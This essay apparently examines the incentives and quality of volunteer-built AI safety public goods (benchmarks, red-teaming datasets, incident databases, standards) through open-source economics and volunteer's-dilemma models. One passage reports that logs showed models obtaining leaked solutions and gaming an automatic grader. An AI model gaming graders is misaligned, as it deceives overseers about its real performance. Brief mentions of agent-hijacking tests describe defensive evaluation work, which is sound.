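# Incentives and quality in volunteer-supplied AI safety public goods

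## What volunteers supply to AI safety

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of what its practitioners use is work that other people made and gave away. Most of this free work is of four kinds. An *evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and consists of tasks, code to run them and a scoring rule. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that has been published and is used to compare models. A *red-teaming dataset* is a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, often with the model's responses. An *incident database* records cases in which AI systems did harm. A *safety framework* is a shared document on how to identify, test for and manage AI risks, such as a formal standard, a code of practice or a community checklist.

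The people who make these public goods include unpaid programmers, contest entrants, academics and employees on loan from technology companies. They are volunteers in the broad sense that users do not pay them a market rate.

### Public goods, and the case for calling safety one

Economists call something a *public good* when one person can use it without leaving less for others, and when nobody can easily keep non-payers out. The first property is non-rivalry and the second is non-excludability. Together they invite *free-riding*, which means using the good without contributing to its cost. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrate the four possible combinations with international examples:

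| | Rival | Non-rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals |
| Non-excludable | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Their case for putting AI safety in the bottom right-hand corner starts with the point that a safety measure protects people far outside the company or country that paid for it. The payer bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it buys less safety than everyone together would want, and each company or government has a reason to wait for another to act first. This supports international coordination and public funding. The Oxford group notes an exception, based on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. An actor with enough at stake may pay for the good whatever anyone else does, and a great power might treat AI safety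 that way.

Blomquist and colleagues also see problems with the framing. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that could do most about it may escape blame for not doing it. Safety research also overlaps with research that makes models more capable, so sharing one can spread the other. For example, a better understanding of a model's inner workings helps people oversee it, but may also help someone build a riskier system. Safety requirements may slow development in poorer countries, and companies that expect to have to give away their safety research may do less of it. The arguments for and against the framing rest on analogies with climate, nuclear safety and public health, and the Oxford group does not measure how much safety work is missing.

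Their analysis distinguishes safety from the tools that produce it. A safer world may be a public good even if the tools are rival or excludable, as computing power and skilled staff are. Open-source evaluation tools are closer to being public goods because people can share them without loss, but unlike clean air they "require active maintenance".

### How public the four products are

An evaluation looks like a textbook public good on the day of its release. Anyone can copy the code and the questions. The trouble is that the questions wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the power of question $j$ to tell leading models apart as

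$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c_t)(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty, $c_t$ is the capability of the best models at time $t$, and $z_j$, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have already got to know the question. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty equals capability. A question therefore fades in two ways: models outgrow it, or it leaks into their training data. Esposito and Zhang classify benchmarks as non-rival, and for copying that is right. But their own $z_j$ sits awkwardly with the label. When a developer trains on the published questions, deliberately or by scraping the web, the scores lose meaning for everyone else who reads them. In that respect a public benchmark has something of the fishery about it.

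The usual remedy is to exclude the public from some of the tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmark makers commonly offer a free public set for quick experiments and hold back a private one. Using private tests can change how advanced a model appears. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about level with American models two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests, it performed like an American model eight months old. Secrecy probably explains only part of that gap, since the model also lagged on a public test that DeepSeek had not reported.

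Red-teaming datasets can be copied just as freely, and they go stale for another reason as well, because developers patch their models against known attacks. CAISI improved AgentDojo, an academic test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), and released the improvements openly. It also found that an upgraded model resisted the previously tested attacks much better, and concluded that testers must keep devising new ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on that model, and CAISI also relied on an automated search for new attacks. CAISI keeps its 30 malicious cybersecurity requests and its sensitive biology questions private. There is a clear case for this caution, since attackers can also use a list of working attacks.

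Incident records come closest to a pure public good, because a true account of an accident stays true however many people read it. The AI Incident Database offers its complete contents for download, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to sort those reports by type of risk and severity of harm. Server capacity, however, is rival. In one November the database sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 complete downloads, and its hosting bill jumped the next month.

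Safety frameworks are public goods except when their publishers charge for them. The text of a standard is non-rival, and a standard arguably becomes more valuable with each new adopter. Yet ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, charge 225 Swiss francs for their standard on managing AI within an organisation, which makes the document a club good. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, publishes its guidance for free and is taking public comments on a draft about evaluation practice until 22 February 2027.

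### Who the volunteers are

Some contributors are unpaid. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they recruited volunteers for Inspect Evals, a free collection of evaluation code that the UK AI Security Institute set up with two non-profit partners. The volunteers joined for five weeks at a time and turned published tests into working code. They gained practice and a public piece of work with their name on it.

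Prize entrants work for a chance to win money. The company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. CAISI, its British counterpart, and several AI developers then analysed the attacks. Prize money also attracted questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. A contest pays for what its rules count as a win, so the rules largely determine where entrants put their effort.

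Academics draw a salary from a university and advance their careers by publishing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a project that gathers evaluation results into a common format, openly uses this incentive by rewarding significant contributions with co-authorship. The paper has 48 authors. Authorship gives people a strong incentive to finish a project but a weak one to maintain it, because they get the credit at publication and a repair two years later adds little to it.

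Several of those 48 work for companies, including IBM, Cisco and Meta. Staff on loan are paid whether or not the project succeeds, and they can stay with it for years if their employer wants. The employer may also have a stake in the result. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gains by tilting a benchmark towards what its own products do well, most plausibly by influencing which questions are included. Companies also lend staff to Inspect AI, the free, shared program on which the collection runs. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire counted more than 50 contributors to the program, including staff of leading AI developers.

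Small paid teams also organise the other contributors. At Inspect Evals, one technical project manager oversaw five to ten volunteer engineers. The UK institute paid for development and maintenance, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. The organisation behind the AI Incident Database began with a staff of seven alongside its volunteers. These employees are volunteers only in that users do not pay them. Their wages continue after release for as long as the grant lasts, so they have a steadier reason to do the dull work than a prize entrant or a paper's author does.

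### One evaluation from design to retirement

The amount of dull work is easier to see by following one test, GPQA, a set of hard science questions from researchers at New York University. Inspect Evals carries a version of it. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers, and their paper *BetterBench* divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. A slightly finer division gives eight jobs. Different people can do each job, and any of them may go undone.

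The first step, *design*, is choosing what to measure and how to interpret the score. GPQA's questions are meant to require graduate-level expertise to answer reliably. Reuel and colleagues recommend that designers also state how well humans do and what score random guessing would earn.

PhD-level experts in biology, chemistry and physics *wrote the tasks* for GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They also wrote the *answer key*, the answers the benchmark counts as correct. The "Diamond" subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

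*Coding* means writing the program that puts each question to a model, extracts the answer from the reply and scores it. A second group often rewrites this program for different software. In the Inspect Evals cohorts, a volunteer wrote a plan covering scope, method and scoring, and the project manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed it before coding began.

Volunteers there *checked* their work by running each other's code in pairs, using automated tests to find breakages, and reading the logs to confirm that a model or a human could complete the tasks. Then they ran a leading model and compared its score with the published one. A difference of more than 5% required investigation. Abbas and colleagues report that such differences were fairly common, because the original researchers often had not published their exact settings. Because money was tight, many contributors tested only 10–20%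 of the questions or stopped at $100. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise. On a 500-question test that a model gets half right, a sample of 50 to 100 questions has a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points, so correct code could easily miss the 5% target.

*Documentation* records how the writers built the questions, what the score means, what the test's limitations are and what licence applies. It also includes instructions that let someone outside the project run the test.

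*Release* into a shared project goes through a *pull request*. The contributor edits a copy of the project's code, then submits the changes as a proposal, which the website displays line by line against the existing version. A *maintainer* has to review it before the project accepts it. Maintainers are the people responsible for reviewing changes, fixing faults and publishing new versions, and until one of them acts, users see no difference. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* promises a review within a couple of days, after a language model has made a first pass. Reviewers test the code and may correct small things themselves, but the contributor has to deal with the problems they raise. Any change that could alter results needs a new version number, so that nobody compares old scores with new ones by accident. (The project now takes repairs and updates this way but no longer accepts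 the code of new evaluations.)

*Repair* has no natural end. Users report wrong answers in the answer key, updates to other software break the code, and each fix requires running the manual tests again. Some faults only show up in use. When CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations, it found models that had obtained leaked solutions or gamed the automatic grader.

*Retirement* is the last job and is easy to put off. In CAISI's July 2026 figures, five strong models scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, with standard errors of around two points. The same five ranged from 41.7% to 80.1% on PortBench, a private programming test. GPQA Diamond is now nearly useless for ranking the best models, but CAISI still used it to confirm that it had set the model up correctly, by reproducing the developer's published score. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable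 models, is a clearer case of retirement. It had stopped taking submissions by March 2025, after 4,576 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its creators said they stopped because its six benchmarks had become obsolete.

### Where the faults end up

A mistake in any of these jobs can have effects far from where it was made. CAISI based its findings about GLM-5.2's capabilities mainly on nine benchmarks, eight of them public. Of the public ones, four came from outside government, with one each from Carnegie Mellon and New York University and two from OpenAI, which develops competing models. CAISI built the other four from hacking challenges at Arizona State University and from mathematics competitions. It ran one of the OpenAI benchmarks using the Inspect Evals code, so a bug in that code would have affected an official American assessment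 of a Chinese model.

Developers quote the same tests when they announce a model, and researchers later compare the published scores, sometimes without knowing which code produced them. Batzner and colleagues cite the case of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. It scored 63.7 with one set of evaluation software and 48.8 with another, a gap of about 15 points from software alone. For comparison, the best freely downloadable model in CAISI's July table trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the best-known programming benchmark.

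## Why people contribute without being paid

Much of the research on this question concerns open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. By September 1999 one such program, Apache, ran 55% of publicly visible web servers, and its developers had given it away. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why so many first-rate programmers would do this. They thought altruism was a poor answer, because many of the beneficiaries were Fortune 500 companies and because it didn't explain why programmers would be more generous than people in other industries.

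Their alternative is a sum that any self-interested person might do. A programmer contributes if

$$(\text{immediate benefit} - \text{immediate cost}) + \text{delayed benefit} > 0$$

In the short term, a programmer who contributes mainly gives up time, which is less of a sacrifice if the work is enjoyable. The immediate benefits are a salary, if a company pays one, and a repair or feature the programmer wanted anyway. The delayed benefits are career prospects (job offers, shares in a start-up, access to venture capital) and recognition from other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group both delayed benefits under the name *signalling*, which means doing visible work partly to show ability to employers, funders or peers.

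In labour economics, a strong signal requires performance that the people who matter can see, that depends substantially on effort, and that reveals something about talent. Open source meets these conditions well because an outsider can read each person's code and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever, whereas a company usually keeps its code secret and a supervisor may have contributed to it. So a gifted administrator at a small college can get noticed by writing free software. Documentation and user support are weaker signals.

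Programmers want an audience, so they want to join projects that they expect other programmers to join. The same project may therefore succeed or fail depending on what everyone expects of it. Lerner and Tirole compare this to academic fads, which leave some fields empty for years but make people in the crowded ones work hard.

The evidence comes from three famous projects. Apache's website credits every contributor, including people who only reported a problem, and several of its programmers went on to jobs at IBM and other companies. But all three projects began because someone had a practical problem. Apache's founders ran web servers and could not get the developers of the existing software to respond to their suggestions. Judging by these cases alone, needing the software explains contributions at least as much as signalling does.

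### Motives that need no audience

Fun and team spirit may be part of why people contribute without being paid. Lerner and Tirole question this in a footnote, arguing that programmers could enjoy the same challenges and companionship in a company, so it is puzzling that anyone would work for nothing to get them. Their argument seems to overlook that volunteers always choose which problem to work on, which employees rarely do. *The Dynamics of Open-Source Contributors*, a later paper by Lerner, Pathak and Tirole, lists the pleasure of a "cool" project, compared with a routine task from an employer, among the benefits of contributing.

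Obscure projects are a bigger problem for the signalling account. Bitzer, Schrettl and Schröder (2004), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Open Source Software Development*, point out that in September 2004 the website SourceForge alone hosted 86,873 open source projects with 910,899 registered contributors. Hardly anyone had heard of most of these projects. A signal has little value if nobody sees it, and people who start a project cannot know that it will become famous.

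Bitzer and colleagues therefore built a model without career rewards. In it, any member of a group could write a piece of free software that would benefit them all, but most would rather someone else did. Person $i$ would gain $z_i$ a year from using the software. Writing it costs $c_i$, but the writer also gets a one-off pleasure $p_i$ from the work and a yearly benefit $g_i$ from having contributed to the community. The person discounts the future at rate $r_i$ and will leave the field at date $T_i$.

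For a few people the pleasure and the gift outweigh the cost by themselves, and they start immediately. Everyone else waits and hopes. Waiting has a limit, though, because the later the software arrives, the fewer years remain in which to use it. The last date at which person $i$ would still bother to write it is

$$\bar t_i = T_i - \frac{1}{r_i}\,\ln\frac{z_i+g_i}{z_i+g_i-r_i(c_i-p_i)}$$

Suppose that two programmers each have ten years left, discount the future at 10% a year, and would get 2 units of benefit a year from using and giving the software. For one of them, the cost of writing it minus the pleasure is 10 units, so writing it would no longer be worthwhile after about year 3. The other enjoys the work more and has a net cost of 5 units, so writing it would still be worthwhile in year 7. If both know all this, the less keen programmer will wait, knowing that the keener one would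 still be willing to write the software after year 3. The keener one knows this too and has nothing to gain by waiting, so writes the software on the first day.

In general, whoever has the latest $\bar t_i$ does the job. That person tends to be young and patient, need the software, enjoy the work, value giving and find programming easy. This description fits the volunteers surveyed at the time, who were about 30 on average and well educated.

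The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and pleasures, which is why the software appears without delay. Strangers on the internet do not have this knowledge. It also assumes that software, once written, lasts forever without further work, so it can explain why someone starts a project but not why anyone maintains it.

Bitzer and colleagues' disagreement with Lerner and Tirole is partly about labels. Bitzer and colleagues count standing among fellow programmers as part of the benefit of giving, whereas Lerner and Tirole count it as signalling. Both accounts allow that some people contribute to gain esteem. They differ mainly on how much it matters that some of the people contributors impress might offer them jobs.

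### What contributors give as their reasons

In 2001 and 2002, Lakhani and Wolf emailed developers on SourceForge projects with more than one member to ask why they contributed (*Why Hackers Do What They Do*, 2005). About a third replied, or 684 people from 287 projects. Each could choose up to three reasons.

| Reason for contributing | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 46.1% | 43.1% |
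| To improve programming skills | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Needs the software outside work | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Believes that source code should be open | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Feels obliged to give something back | 29.6% | 26.9% |
| Likes working with the team | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| Needs the software at work | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| To enhance professional status | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| To enhance reputation among open source developers | 12.0% | 9.5% |

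Counting both kinds of need, 58.7% of all respondents wanted the software for themselves. The reasons closest to signalling ranked lowest. Professional status mattered more to paid contributors than to volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people do unpaid work mainly to get a job. Learning is hard to classify, because a person may improve a skill for its own sake or to earn money from it.

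Some of this work was paid. The "paid" group made up about 40% of the sample, but it includes everyone whose supervisor knew they worked on the project during office hours. Only 13% of respondents received direct payment for it. Lerner and colleagues sorted contributors to about 100 projects by email address and found that those with company addresses made up 21% of contributors in the smallest quarter of projects and 44% in the largest quarter.

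Lakhani and Wolf's best-known claim is that feeling creative drives effort more than anything else. In their regression, people who called the project one of their most creative experiences worked more hours on it, and this effect was nearly twice that of being paid. But a quarter of respondents had spent no time on the project in the past week, and because zero has no logarithm, Lakhani and Wolf entered their hours as 0.00005. On a logarithmic scale, this makes the step from no work to one hour more than twice as large as the step from one hour to 75. The regression therefore mostly separates people who worked that week from people who didn't. It explains only 18% of the variation, and people may well remember a project as more creative when they have just been working on it.

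In the summer of 2020, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues repeated questions from the early surveys for *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021). Of the 242 usable replies, 46% came through a link on Twitter and 19% through the researchers' own contacts, so the sample leans towards people who like talking about open source. Learning still ranked first, with 93% agreeing that it was a reason to contribute. Reputation had risen from last place on Lakhani and Wolf's list to fifth, and needing the software for work had fallen from third to seventh. The rise of reputation is doubtful, however, because compared with Hars and Ou's survey of 81 people from the same early period, it had fallen from third to fifth.

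How much people seem to care about their careers depends heavily on how researchers ask. When Gerosa and colleagues showed respondents a statement about career opportunities, 67% agreed with it, but only 7% mentioned their careers when asked in an open question why they continued to contribute. These results can be used to argue either for or against signalling as a motive. Surveys of motives are also unlikely to settle how much signalling matters, because people can send a signal without meaning to. Belenzon and Schankerman (2014) avoided this problem by inferring developers' motives from which projects they joined and wrote code for. They found that intrinsic motivation, reputation and signalling to employers all played important roles, which is probably the fairest short answer to why people contribute.

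Motives also change with time. Among Gerosa and colleagues' respondents, 29% said they started because they needed the software, and 22% gave that as a reason to continue. Fun rose from 9% as a reason to start to 19% as a reason to continue, and altruism rose from 18% to 27%. The odds of mentioning a career as a reason to continue were ten times as high for people with three years' experience or less as for those with 15 years or more. The odds of mentioning pay or altruism were more than five times as high for the more experienced group. Some of this pattern must come from people leaving, because novices who contribute to get a job and stop once they have one won't be among the experienced contributors surveyed 15 years later.

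### Whether employers notice

If unpaid work is a signal to employers, it should raise contributors' wages. Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects*, using Apache, which gives its contributors public ranks. Newcomers are "developers". Those who do good work consistently over a period may become "committers", who can change the official code directly. There are three higher ranks.

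Hann and colleagues compared contributors' pay in 2000 with their rank and number of accepted changes in 1999. Contributors ranked committer or higher earned about 29% more than developers with similar education, experience and employers. The number of accepted changes made no significant difference to pay. If employers had been paying for skills learned on the project, people who had done more should have earned more. The researchers conclude that employers treat rank as evidence of qualities that are otherwise hard to see, such as good judgement and the ability to persuade colleagues.

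The 29% figure is uncertain. The sample was 137 people in the United States, and 93 of them had made their first contribution in 2000 or later, so the comparison included a few dozen committers at most. Apache also promotes people for their ability, which their employers may have noticed at work and paid more for without ever looking at Apache. Still, the contrast between rank and volume suggests that contributors gain by doing enough to earn a recognised title, and may gain little by continuing to send in fixes afterwards. Contributors above the rank of committer, some of whom took on planning and release schedules, earned slightly less on average than committers.

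### Whether money spoils the motive

Paying volunteers may cause *crowding out*, in which a reward weakens a person's own wish to do the work. Psychologists have found this effect in many experiments, but Lakhani and Wolf looked for it among open source contributors and did not find it. Paid contributors spent 17.7 hours a week on open source, compared with 11.7 for volunteers, and felt just as creative. However, employers choose whom to pay, so these figures don't show how volunteers would respond if they started receiving money.

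The best evidence on how money affects volunteers' contributions comes from *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, a study of about 100,000 users of GitHub, the website where most open source development happens. In 2019 GitHub launched a scheme that lets people send money to developers they like. The study compares changes in behaviour among developers who joined, or who received money, with changes among others over the same period. Developers who joined became more productive, though joining alone brings no money. Those who then received sponsorship started fewer new projects, and the decline lasted. Their community work fell by a similar amount, but their coding effort did not. On balance the scheme seems to have increased innovation.

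Maas's *Open-Source Software Creators*, a summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the researchers' guess that payment makes a task seem harder and less enjoyable, perhaps because the developer now works to satisfy a funder. The size of the payment did not affect the fall in new projects, which fits that guess. If developers were working less because they had more money, larger payments should have had larger effects. Alternatively, people may work hard to attract a sponsor and relax once they have one.

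The drop in new projects may not be a loss. A developer who writes as much code as before but starts fewer projects may be spending more time on existing software, which could help a neglected public good. The fall in community work is more worrying, since a shared project depends on people who help others. These findings are weak evidence about the effect of wages, because an employer can assign specific tedious work, while an admirer's donation doesn't require any particular task.

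### The same motives in AI safety

Published accounts by AI safety contributors are scarce. The six contributors discussed here all stayed with the work long enough to write about it, so people who tried it and quit are not represented. Most were writing for readers they hoped to recruit or persuade to fund them. Their accounts can show that a motive exists in this field, but not how common it is.

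Anthony Duong asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, to work full-time on Inspect, the evaluation software that the UK AI Security Institute's collection uses. The stated goals were to improve the software, add evaluations, test Duong's fit for this kind of engineering, and "build career capital". The last two are investments of the kind that Lerner and Tirole describe. Duong's visible record of work on free AI safety software persuaded a funder. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, pointed to that work in supporting the application.

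Duong planned two months of work and did seven, the last five unpaid, then asked for a third grant of $10,000. By then the maintainers had accepted 56 of Duong's pull requests: 28 to Inspect itself, 25 to the collection of evaluations and three to related tools. Duong had estimated the industry salary that the grants were meant to replace at about $15,000 a month. At that rate, seven months would have cost an employer about $105,000, while the two grants provided $20,000. Career capital may explain why somebody starts on such terms, but working unpaid for five months looks more like attachment to the work, or a bet that a longer grant would come through. Duong wrote of wanting both to continue and to find long-term funding, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

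In *fit testing ai benchmarking*, a former iPhone software engineer named Declan describes a three-week project taken on while changing careers and trying out several kinds of work. CaML, an organisation that builds benchmarks of how AI models regard animals and other non-human beings, had asked for someone to add its test of moral reasoning under uncertainty to Inspect Evals. Declan enjoyed the work more than any other project of the career change, found it similar to the old job, and thought it likely to lead to a new one.

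Declan was less sure that the work did any good. Some people in AI safety argued that most evaluations help developers make models more capable, because a published test becomes a target. The reviewer of Declan's code, who heads technology and standards at Inspect Evals, replied that this concern has some force, and that anyone planning to publish an evaluation should ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it. The answer might be no for advanced mathematics, but one might want companies to train on a test of moral reasoning. Open source programmers of the 1990s seldom had to wonder whether a working contribution made the world worse, but people who volunteer to reduce a danger do, and the doubt makes contributing less enjoyable.

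At the AI Incident Database, the motives are more mixed. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes how four editors came to join, two as volunteers and two as staff. Kate Perkins, a volunteer who works on responsible AI, read a magazine article about the database in June 2021, liked its aim of learning from past harms, and started submitting reports. She became an editor 17 months later. Khoa Lam made an interactive timeline of the incidents out of curiosity, then applied for a paid editor post. Janet Schwartz, also on the staff, had talked with the founder some years earlier about their shared interest in big data. She asked to join when she learned he was setting up an organisation to support the database.

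Half of the database's active editors were promoted because they had submitted many good incidents, and the website ranks submitters on a public leaderboard. This resembles Apache's promotion of committers, though nobody has checked whether the title of incident editor raises anyone's pay. The same post asks readers to submit incidents and become editors, so it was unlikely to feature a volunteer who found the work tedious. Even so, the editors complain of long searches for the date of the first harm, or for the company that built the system, when a report leaves these out.

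Personal need for the product was the most common reason in Lakhani and Wolf's survey, but it hardly comes up in these accounts. Declan had no use for a test of moral reasoning, and Duong was building tools largely for other people's research. Both would benefit from safer AI, but that benefit barely depends on whether one more benchmark exists. In Bitzer and colleagues' model, $z_i$ is close to zero, so enjoyment, generosity or career prospects have to motivate the work. Organisations that run evaluations do need the software, so they have a reason to lend staff to it. Among the six individuals, only Daniel Atherton resembles the programmer who builds a tool because he needs it. He was already cataloguing AI incidents for other work before he volunteered at the database.

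## Why voluntary supply falls short

Enjoyment, generosity and career hopes get some free work done. Whether they get enough done is a separate matter, for which economists have a standard test. Supply of a public good is efficient when the marginal benefits of all $N$ users, added together, equal the marginal cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} MB_i = MC$$

"Marginal" refers to one more unit, such as one more hour of maintenance. The benefits to different people add up because public goods are non-rival. But someone deciding alone whether to do the work compares $MC$ with their own $MB_i$ and ignores the benefits to everyone else.

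Suppose an hour of software maintenance costs £50 and is worth £5 to each of 100 users. The hour would create £500 of value, but no user does it alone because they would be £45 worse off. If every user paid 50p, they could cover the cost, but each of them can refuse and still use the repaired software. Collecting 50p from 100 strangers might also cost more than £50.

Other motives can fill part of this gap. In their research review *Open Source Software*, Maurer and Scotchmer (2006) point out that signalling and the wish to learn can also lead to oversupply, since these rewards don't depend on how much users gain. So a field could produce more new benchmarks than it needs while doing too little to repair old ones.

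The gap widens as a product gains users. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian considers users who each gain $v$ if a shared system works. The chance that it works is $P(x)$, where $x$ is everyone's total effort, and effort costs $c$ an hour. A user acting alone stops when $vP'(x) = c$, but the efficient stopping point for $N$ users is where $NvP'(x) = c$. Suppose $P(x) = 1 - e^{-x/10}$, each of 100 users gains £1,000 from a working system, and an hour again costs £50. One user would stop after about 7 hours, when the system has a 50% chance of working. No other user would add an eighth hour, because each has the same costs and benefits. The efficient amount is 53 hours, which gives a 99.5% chance. With 1,000 users, the efficient amount would be higher, but volunteers would still supply about 7 hours.

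### The volunteer's dilemma

In the £50 example, nobody gains by doing the job. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that a job can also go undone when everybody would gain by doing it. Each of $N$ people gets a benefit $b$ if at least one of them does the job, and anyone who does it pays a cost $c < b$. They all decide at the same time, without talking.

If everyone behaves alike, each must abstain with some probability $q$. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good. A volunteer gets $b - c$ for certain. Someone who abstains gets $b$ unless the other $N-1$ people all abstain too. Therefore

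$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{N-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(N-1)}$$

The job goes undone when all $N$ people abstain, which has probability

$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}$$

| People | Each abstains ($c/b = 0.1$) | Average number of volunteers ($c/b = 0.1$) | Job undone ($c/b = 0.1$) | Job undone ($c/b = 0.5$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 1% | 25% |
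| 10 | 77.4% | 2.3 | 7.7% | 46% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 2.3 | 9.8% | 50% |

The chance that everybody *else* abstains is $c/b$ whatever the size of the group, so the chance that the job goes undone cannot exceed $c/b$. The dilemma is therefore fairly mild when $c$ is small relative to $b$. Effort is also wasted, since in a group of ten an average of 2.3 people do a job that needs one. Because doing the job and abstaining are equally good options, everybody ends up with $b - c$ on average, which they could have had by doing the job, so the opportunity to free-ride makes nobody better off.

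These results depend on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same cost and benefit, knows this, knows how many others there are, and cares only about their own payoff. They also assume that people decide only once and that a second volunteer adds nothing. Even under these assumptions, the game has $N$ other equilibria. In each, one particular person does the job and the rest rely on that person to do it. A project can reach one of these equilibria by letting people claim tasks in public.

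In experiments, large groups do better than the formula implies. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, put 648 people into groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group got €10 if anybody volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. In a group of 103 at the lower cost, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% would volunteer, but 21% did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while groups of three had one only 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. However, the result for the largest sizes comes from only four groups, one of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in smaller groups. Individuals volunteered less often as group size increased, as the theory predicts, but larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often.

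Outside the laboratory, group size may matter even less. In *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2020) hired almost 2,800 people on an online labour market for a simple rating task, then asked whether they would do another round. One volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. People were more willing when their pay depended only on their own work, so they were tempted to free-ride, but team size, which went up to 400, had no effect on their willingness.

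Some people volunteer partly because they like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everyone in a group except one member, then asked who would give up some money to help that person. When helping cost $1, 22% volunteered at the first possible instant, rising to 36% if the experimenters were going to name the donor to the room. When it cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that such people are enough to overcome free-riding unless the good needs widespread participation. This is encouraging for small one-off jobs, such as reporting a wrong answer in a benchmark, but less so for maintaining the benchmark for two years, because fewer people volunteered immediately at the higher cost and naming the donor made less difference.

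The dilemma fits organisations better than individual contributors. Most of the individual contributors to AI safety who have described their motives had little use for the product, so $b$ was below $c$ for them, as it was for the 100 users with the £50 repair. Ten institutes and companies, however, might each find it worth fixing a shared tool and each hope that another will.

### Programmers who can divide the work

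Johnson (2002), in *Open Source Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to programmers whose costs and benefits differ and whose attempts may fail. Programmer $i$ makes an attempt if

$$\Delta p_i \, v_i > c_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the software to that programmer, $c_i$ is the cost of trying, and $\Delta p_i$ is how much the attempt raises the chance that at least one person succeeds. The more other people are likely to try, the smaller $\Delta p_i$ becomes.

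In the model Maurer and Scotchmer describe, an extra programmer usually makes the software more likely to be developed. But if there is a limit to how far anyone's benefit exceeds their cost, the number of programmers who do the work levels off as the community grows, and further newcomers mostly free ride. Total effort stays below the efficient amount because no one considers the gains to other users.

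Dividing a program into modules can get it written when no volunteer would write all of it. Suppose a program is worth ten hours' work to each of two programmers. One could write the scoring code in six hours but would need 20 for the interface, while the other would need 20 for the scoring code and six for the interface. Neither would spend 26 hours writing the whole program, but each will do the six-hour part if confident that the other will too. Division can also reduce development, because someone who would have written the entire program may now wait for others to supply parts of it, and one missing part can make the rest useless. In Johnson's model, whether modules increase development depends on whether the number of developers exceeds a critical size. Inspect Evals is well suited to division because its tests are separate. If one volunteer never finishes a test, the others still run,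 though all of them depend on the same underlying software.

### Who gives in first

Somebody who puts off a task today can still do it next week, so potential volunteers often wait for someone else to act. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) assumes that everyone values the good equally but each person knows only their own cost of providing it. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost provides the good, but only after a delay.

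When users wait for each other to fix a shared problem, the delay can cost them far more than the fix. Suppose a broken test costs each of 100 users £5 a week, and any one of them could repair it for £50. A user who expected it to stay broken for more than ten weeks would gain by repairing it. But a user who waits a week in the hope that someone else will act loses only £5, while the group loses £500, ten times the price of the repair.

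Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, asked who volunteers for a task when everyone knows how burdensome it would be for each of the others. In their model, people eventually retire or move on, so each has a last date on which volunteering is worthwhile, and the person with the latest date volunteers at once. Bitzer and colleagues later used the same logic in a model of programmers.

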